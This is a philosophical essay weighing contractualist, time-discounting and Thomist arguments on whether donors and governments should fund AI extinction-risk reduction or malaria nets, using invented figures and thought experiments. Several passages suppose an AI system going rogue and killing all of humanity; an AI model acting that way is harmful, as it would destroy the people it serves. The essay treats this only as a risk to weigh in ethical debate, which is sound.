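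Another reader supposed that one missile will certainly kill Bob, while another will kill a thousand residents of a city, though nobody knows which residents. On the ex ante view, we should shoot down the missile heading for Bob. Fischer calls this problem bad "but not a dealbreaker". He says every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere, so he consults several and looks for actions that most of them support. This is reasonable, but it means trusting each theory least where its verdicts are least believable. The ex ante view is least believable when it puts one person's certain death before small risks of death to a great many people, and the argument against reducing extinction risk depends on such comparisons.

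### One donor and one government

The verdict also depends on who is acting. Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor can either buy nets that lower each of 4,000 children's risk of death by one in a thousand, or spend the same money on research that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe killing all eight billion people by one in a billion. Suppose also that a government can pass a law that lowers the chance of such a catastrophe from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

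| Act | People protected | Reduction in each person's risk | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor buys nets | 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 |
| Donor pays for AI research | 8 billion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 8 |
| Government passes a law | 8 billion | 1 in 40 | 200 million |

The research saves twice as many lives on average as the nets, but each child's claim to a net is a million times as strong as anyone's claim to the research. So on the ex ante view the donor should buy nets. The government's law improves everyone's chances by 2.5 percentage points, which gives each person a claim 25 times as strong as a child's claim to a net. The law also protects the children who need nets. The ex ante view therefore implies that the government should act on AI, even though the donor should not.

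If 25 million donors each paid for research, they would together lower the risk by 2.5 points, as much as the law does. Yet under the theory, each of them separately should buy nets. If they all did, they would have enough nets for a hundred billion children, far more children than there are. Long before they had bought that many, the strongest remaining claims would be to other things, possibly including protection from catastrophe.

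One commenter found the same pattern in real figures. Where the foundation works, malaria typically kills fewer than three people in a thousand each year, and a net lasts about two years, so it lowers the average recipient's risk by at most about 0.6 percentage points. A gift of $100,000 to AI safety is unlikely to lower anyone's risk by that much, because it would pay no more than two people for a year, and probably less than one at most organisations that work on such risks. Spending $100 million on nets would protect more people but would not protect any of them better. The same sum spent on AI safety every year might lower everyone's risk by more than a point, if people who worry about AI are right. Nets might still lower each person's risk more if they went to people with weak immune systems, whose risk could fall by as much as 15 points. Fischer agreed that these are the numbers that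 matter, but he expected them to favour nets because he is pessimistic about our ability to reduce the risk from AI.

So it matters whether we ask what one donor should do or what many people should do together. If there is no organised effort and her gift would change almost nothing, she can defend buying bed nets. But eight billion people have a substantial claim on those who could halve the risk by acting together, and no member of that group can dismiss the claim just because she could do little alone.

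Even the government's case fails if we apply contractualism strictly. Suppose the money needed to enforce the law could instead cure one patient who will otherwise certainly die. His claim to the cure is forty times as strong as anyone's claim to the law. A contractualist would therefore have to cure him and accept 200 million more deaths on average, which is indefensible as a policy.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, offers a way to avoid this result. In the paper's main case, there is one chance in 10,000 that eight million New Yorkers will die, and a hundred Texans will certainly die. You can protect only one group. Protecting New York saves 800 lives on average. Some theories hold that enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but that no number of headaches can. These theories usually treat a New Yorker's slight chance of dying like a headache. Francis objects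 that the New Yorker stands to lose her life, so a slight risk of death should always count against a certain death, though it should count for less.

This gives the right answer for the government but reverses the advice to the donor. Eight billion risks of one in a billion now add up to eight expected deaths, so she should pay for the research. The verdict would no longer depend on who acts, and the theory would differ much less from simply counting expected lives. Tiny chances of enormous disasters would also dominate her choices. Nobody can check whether such a chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, so a cautious donor has good reason to distrust these figures, whichever moral theory she holds.

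Contractualists who refuse to add up claims at all have another defence, which Francis credits to Otsuka. They can ask which policy is in each person's interest ex ante, before anyone knows who will need help. Suppose a government could spend the same money on the law or on treating a million patients who would otherwise die. Before anyone falls ill, each of eight billion people has a one in 8,000 chance of being one of those patients, and gains 200 times as much from the law as from the treatment. The government can therefore justify the law to each citizen separately. But once the patients are known, the ex ante view favours treating them, just as it favours rescuing a trapped miner whose colleagues had all preferred safer tunnels. The defence works only if the government may keep to a policy after learning who loses from it.

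### When everyone lives or everyone dies

Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, the view that in many situations we ought to do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future. Her argument also applies to contractualists who take the ex post view and so look at the harm people actually suffer.

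In Curran's example, a hundred million people each have a 0.005 per cent chance of developing a fatal disease, so 5,000 will die on average. We can give them all a pill that removes the risk or cure Arthur, who already has the disease, but not both. On the ex ante view we should cure Arthur. An ex post contractualist seems able to choose the pill, since about 5,000 people will have complaints as strong as Arthur's. Curran points out that this works only if the risks are independent. If a single event will kill either all hundred million or nobody, there is no possible outcome in which 5,000 people die. Each person's complaint of death is then discounted by 99.995 per cent, and Arthur's outweighs every one of them. Curran says that an asteroid strike, a supervolcano and AI going rogue all threaten people in this way.

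She sees that her argument may count against contractualism. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million people in the city below. A government can fund an engineering project that would protect them, or spend the same money to save Donald, who has a fatal illness. Surely the government may protect the city, yet under both versions of contractualism, it must save Donald.

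Curran's first answer is that the government can justify a whole programme of such projects. One project will probably save nobody, but a hundred projects in a hundred places probably will save somebody, and those people's complaints are then strong. She admits that if the programme has only a 70 per cent chance of saving lives, their complaints are still weaker than Donald's, so a contractualist would have to allow some adding up of complaints. She also admits that officials could attach a useless project to a successful programme and claim the same justification for it. She thinks this approach is ill suited to catastrophic risks, because each measure changes the odds so little that a programme would need an impossible number of them.

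Her other answer is that the chance of saving lives can be low for different reasons. We know how to evacuate a city, and an evacuation plan is unlikely to save anyone this year only because the volcano is unlikely to erupt. Over a long enough period, an eruption becomes probable, so the plan will probably save lives. By contrast, we can do little for people in the far future because we cannot reliably control what happens then, and a longer period does not make success more likely.

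The danger from AI falls somewhere between these examples. Nobody yet knows whether methods for controlling very powerful systems will work, but preventing a disaster that could kill people now alive does not require controlling events thousands of years away. Nor can humanity wait for several such disasters to find out whether a safety programme works. If a law would halve a 5 per cent risk, it is hard to see why it needs any further justification.

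Curran thinks that contractualism can still guide people who care about the far future. On the ex ante view, they should prefer measures that are likely to benefit each person. She mentions leaving money in trust, and spending on research, health and literacy to speed up progress. But even a reliable measure may do little for any one person, as when everybody who will ever live gets the benefits of progress five years early. On the ex post view, they should choose measures that greatly change the probability of a good or bad outcome. This rules out giving in to what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises such a vast benefit in return for your wallet that handing it over has a high expected value, even if you barely believe him.

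### One certain death or a small chance of a thousand

The point about shared risks matters most for catastrophe, and it can be tested with a simple case. Two camps each hold a thousand prisoners. In the lottery camp, the guards will draw one name and shoot that prisoner. In the all-or-none camp, the guards will draw a number from one to a thousand and shoot everyone if it is one. You can stop only one of the draws. Every prisoner has a one in a thousand chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths in each camp is one.

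An ex ante contractualist must treat the camps alike, because every prisoner has the same prospects. Curran's version of the ex post view favours helping the lottery camp, because someone there will certainly have a complaint of death, while the thousand complaints in the all-or-none camp are each discounted by 99.9 per cent. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) starts from a version of the ex post view that does not discount complaints for improbability. Someone who held that version and let numbers break ties would apparently have to help the all-or-none camp, because a thousand undiscounted complaints of death outnumber one. They would have to do so even if the guards there drew from a million numbers instead of a thousand, which is a good reason to discount.

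I think we should treat the two camps alike, as the ex ante view does, and that Curran is wrong to let shared risk weaken the case for preventing a catastrophe. Curran's preference for the lottery camp has some appeal, because stopping that draw certainly saves a life, while stopping the other almost certainly changes nothing. But if a prisoner in the all-or-none camp could transfer to the lottery camp, and cared only about her own survival, she would have no reason to prefer either. Contractualism is supposed to rest on the reasons that each person has, and she would find it odd to learn that her claim is weaker because her companions would die with her. Although stopping the draw in her camp would rarely save anyone, when it did, it would save a thousand people.

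Most people also care about more than their own survival. A mother whose family is in the lottery camp knows that at most one of them will die. In the all-or-none camp, she has the same chance of losing each child, but if one dies they all die, leaving nobody to remember them or finish what they began. A contractualist can count this reason because it is her own, not a sum of other people's. Applied to humanity as a whole, it makes each person's claim to protection from catastrophe somewhat stronger than her own chance of dying would suggest.

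### People who may never exist

So far the arithmetic has included only people now alive. Longtermists give more weight to the far larger number who might live later, but these people fall into two groups. A catastrophe in 2150 would kill people who have not been born yet and prevent the births of everyone who would have lived afterwards.

The future people whom a catastrophe would kill will exist, and they will lose their lives if it happens. Rethink Priorities discounts their claims almost to nothing because any particular future person is very unlikely to be born. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even if we knew who the parents would be, we could not predict which child they would have. But we can be confident that somebody will be born. A firm that buries poison under a town, knowing it will reach the wells in 2150, cannot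 excuse itself by saying that each possible victim will probably never exist.

A commenter raised this difficulty with an example credited to Parfit, in which someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it twenty years later. Fischer answered that leaving the glass there is callous, but that the future child could not reasonably object if burying it meant neglecting somebody's weighty interests today. His answer would also cover the poison if removing it took nothing important from anyone now alive. It would be less convincing if the poison would kill the whole town and removing it meant leaving one sick person untreated.

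People who would never be born are in a different position, because if the catastrophe happens there will be nobody to complain of having missed a life. Zameska uses an example to explain why this matters to contractualists. You must either pull the trigger of a revolver that is pointed at someone and has a bullet in one of its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska thinks you should destroy the box, because contractualism requires us to justify our acts to actual people, and the person in front of the revolver certainly exists. If you pull the trigger and the box turns out to be empty, you will have endangered him for nobody's benefit.

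This argument is doubtful when applied to boxes. Anyone inside is as real as the man facing the revolver, and a demolition crew that is unsure whether a building is empty has to check. The argument is much better when applied to people whose existence depends on what we do. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later will certainly never exist. Curran does not rely on this point. She assumes for the sake of argument that future people can complain just as present people can, and still finds their claims weak, because we can do so little to improve any one future person's prospects.

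Contractualism may therefore leave out one of the worst things about extinction, which is that there would be no more human lives. Many people will think this is a gap in the theory, and Scanlon himself says that it covers only what people owe to one another. But the case for the government's law does not depend on filling the gap, because the 200 million expected deaths are all deaths of people now alive.

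### Favouring the present

Someone who adds up wellbeing across people may still care more about the present than the future, as Lloyd does within limits. Beard and Kaczmarek defend a preference for present wellbeing and deny that it leaves little reason to worry about extinction, even though most of what humanity would lose lies far in the future.

Part of Beard and Kaczmarek's defence is a story about two collapsed mineshafts joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from shaft A to shaft B. Injured miners in B can get help from people in either shaft, while those in A depend entirely on others in A. Beard and Kaczmarek think that someone in A should therefore give priority to the injured miners there, although every miner's life matters equally. Time works like the tunnel, because we can help later people but they cannot help us. This argument favours people who are hungry today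 over people who will be hungry in a century, whom others will be able to feed. But it gives us no reason to leave an approaching catastrophe to later generations. If extinction comes in our lifetime, there will be no later generations, and if it comes afterwards, we may still have the last chance to prevent it.

Beard and Kaczmarek also distinguish making the future slightly better from ensuring there is one. If we don't discount future wellbeing at all, a loss of 0.01 per cent of wellbeing in 100,000 years' time could matter as much as the loss of half of all wellbeing today. Discounting makes slight improvements to the distant future almost irrelevant. They say it also reduces our obligation to prevent extinction, but only to a "relatively small and unimportant" degree.

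A constant discount greatly reduces the value of the future. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for a billion years at its present size and level of wellbeing. If we discount wellbeing by 1 per cent a year, that whole future counts for only as much as a hundred years of everyone's present wellbeing. A law that lowers the chance of losing this future by 2.5 percentage points is then worth two and a half years of the wellbeing of everyone alive, which is more than almost any other law could achieve. So discounting removes most of the astronomical value that longtermists cite, but it still leaves the government with a very strong reason to act.

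It also weakens the argument for rushing to build a technologically mature civilisation across the stars, which might contain so much wellbeing that reaching it sooner would seem worth almost any sacrifice by people now alive. Someone who favours the present will reject that sacrifice while still wanting humanity to survive. Beard and Kaczmarek find the argument in a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, although Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should concentrate on reducing existential risk. They suggest that many of the dangers we face come from a rush towards such a civilisation.

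### A Thomist account

In other moral theories, the strength of the duty does not depend on anyone's claim. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas to consider what would be wrong with humanity causing its own extinction, apart from the wrong of killing the last people.

Aquinas held that people's natural inclinations, including the inclination to have and raise children, reveal what God intends for them. Humanity as a whole has the task of having and raising children, though no particular person does. If we destroyed ourselves, we would together fail at this task completely and permanently. Aquinas also held that the gravest sin is pride, meaning reaching for powers that belong to God. A species that died from a technology it wrongly thought it could control would be guilty of pride on the largest scale,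 and would in effect have decided that billions of people should never live. On this view, human beings are also made in God's image, so their disappearance would remove the most valuable thing in the physical world. Riedener thinks non-religious people could accept versions of these ideas, such as that human beings should respect their limits and that humanity has a special value.

Riedener then considers the objection that extinction is not imminent, and that Christians should attend first to the wounded person by the road. Aquinas did think that charity should favour those closest to us. But Riedener replies that avoiding self-inflicted extinction is a perfect duty not to do something, rather than a matter of charity. Such duties do not weaken with time, since an act that will kill someone in a thousand years is just as wrong as one that will kill him next month. People also cannot make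 up for breaking this duty by being generous elsewhere. The fact that nobody would intend the extinction is no excuse, just as a driver who speeds through a pedestrian crossing is not excused because he only meant to be on time for a meeting.

Riedener's account supports the same conclusion about developers as the duty not to endanger others. It also explains why it would matter that nobody came after us, which contractualist theories may leave out. But Riedener limits his argument to extinction that humans cause and that leaves no other intelligent beings in our place. He leaves open whether being replaced by a more perfect intelligence would be a failure or a fulfilment of our nature, so he does not settle the much-discussed case in which AI systems outlive humanity.

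He also writes mainly about what humanity must do collectively, so his practical advice is hard to derive from his argument. He concludes that Christians have strong reasons to give money to reduce such risks, even at the expense of charity. But if the duty is perfect because it forbids us to cause our own extinction, it binds most strictly those whose acts could cause it. Someone who gives to safety research helps stop other people from breaking the duty, which is good but is a form of help. A donor who has no part in building dangerous systems does not break a perfect duty by buying malaria nets instead.
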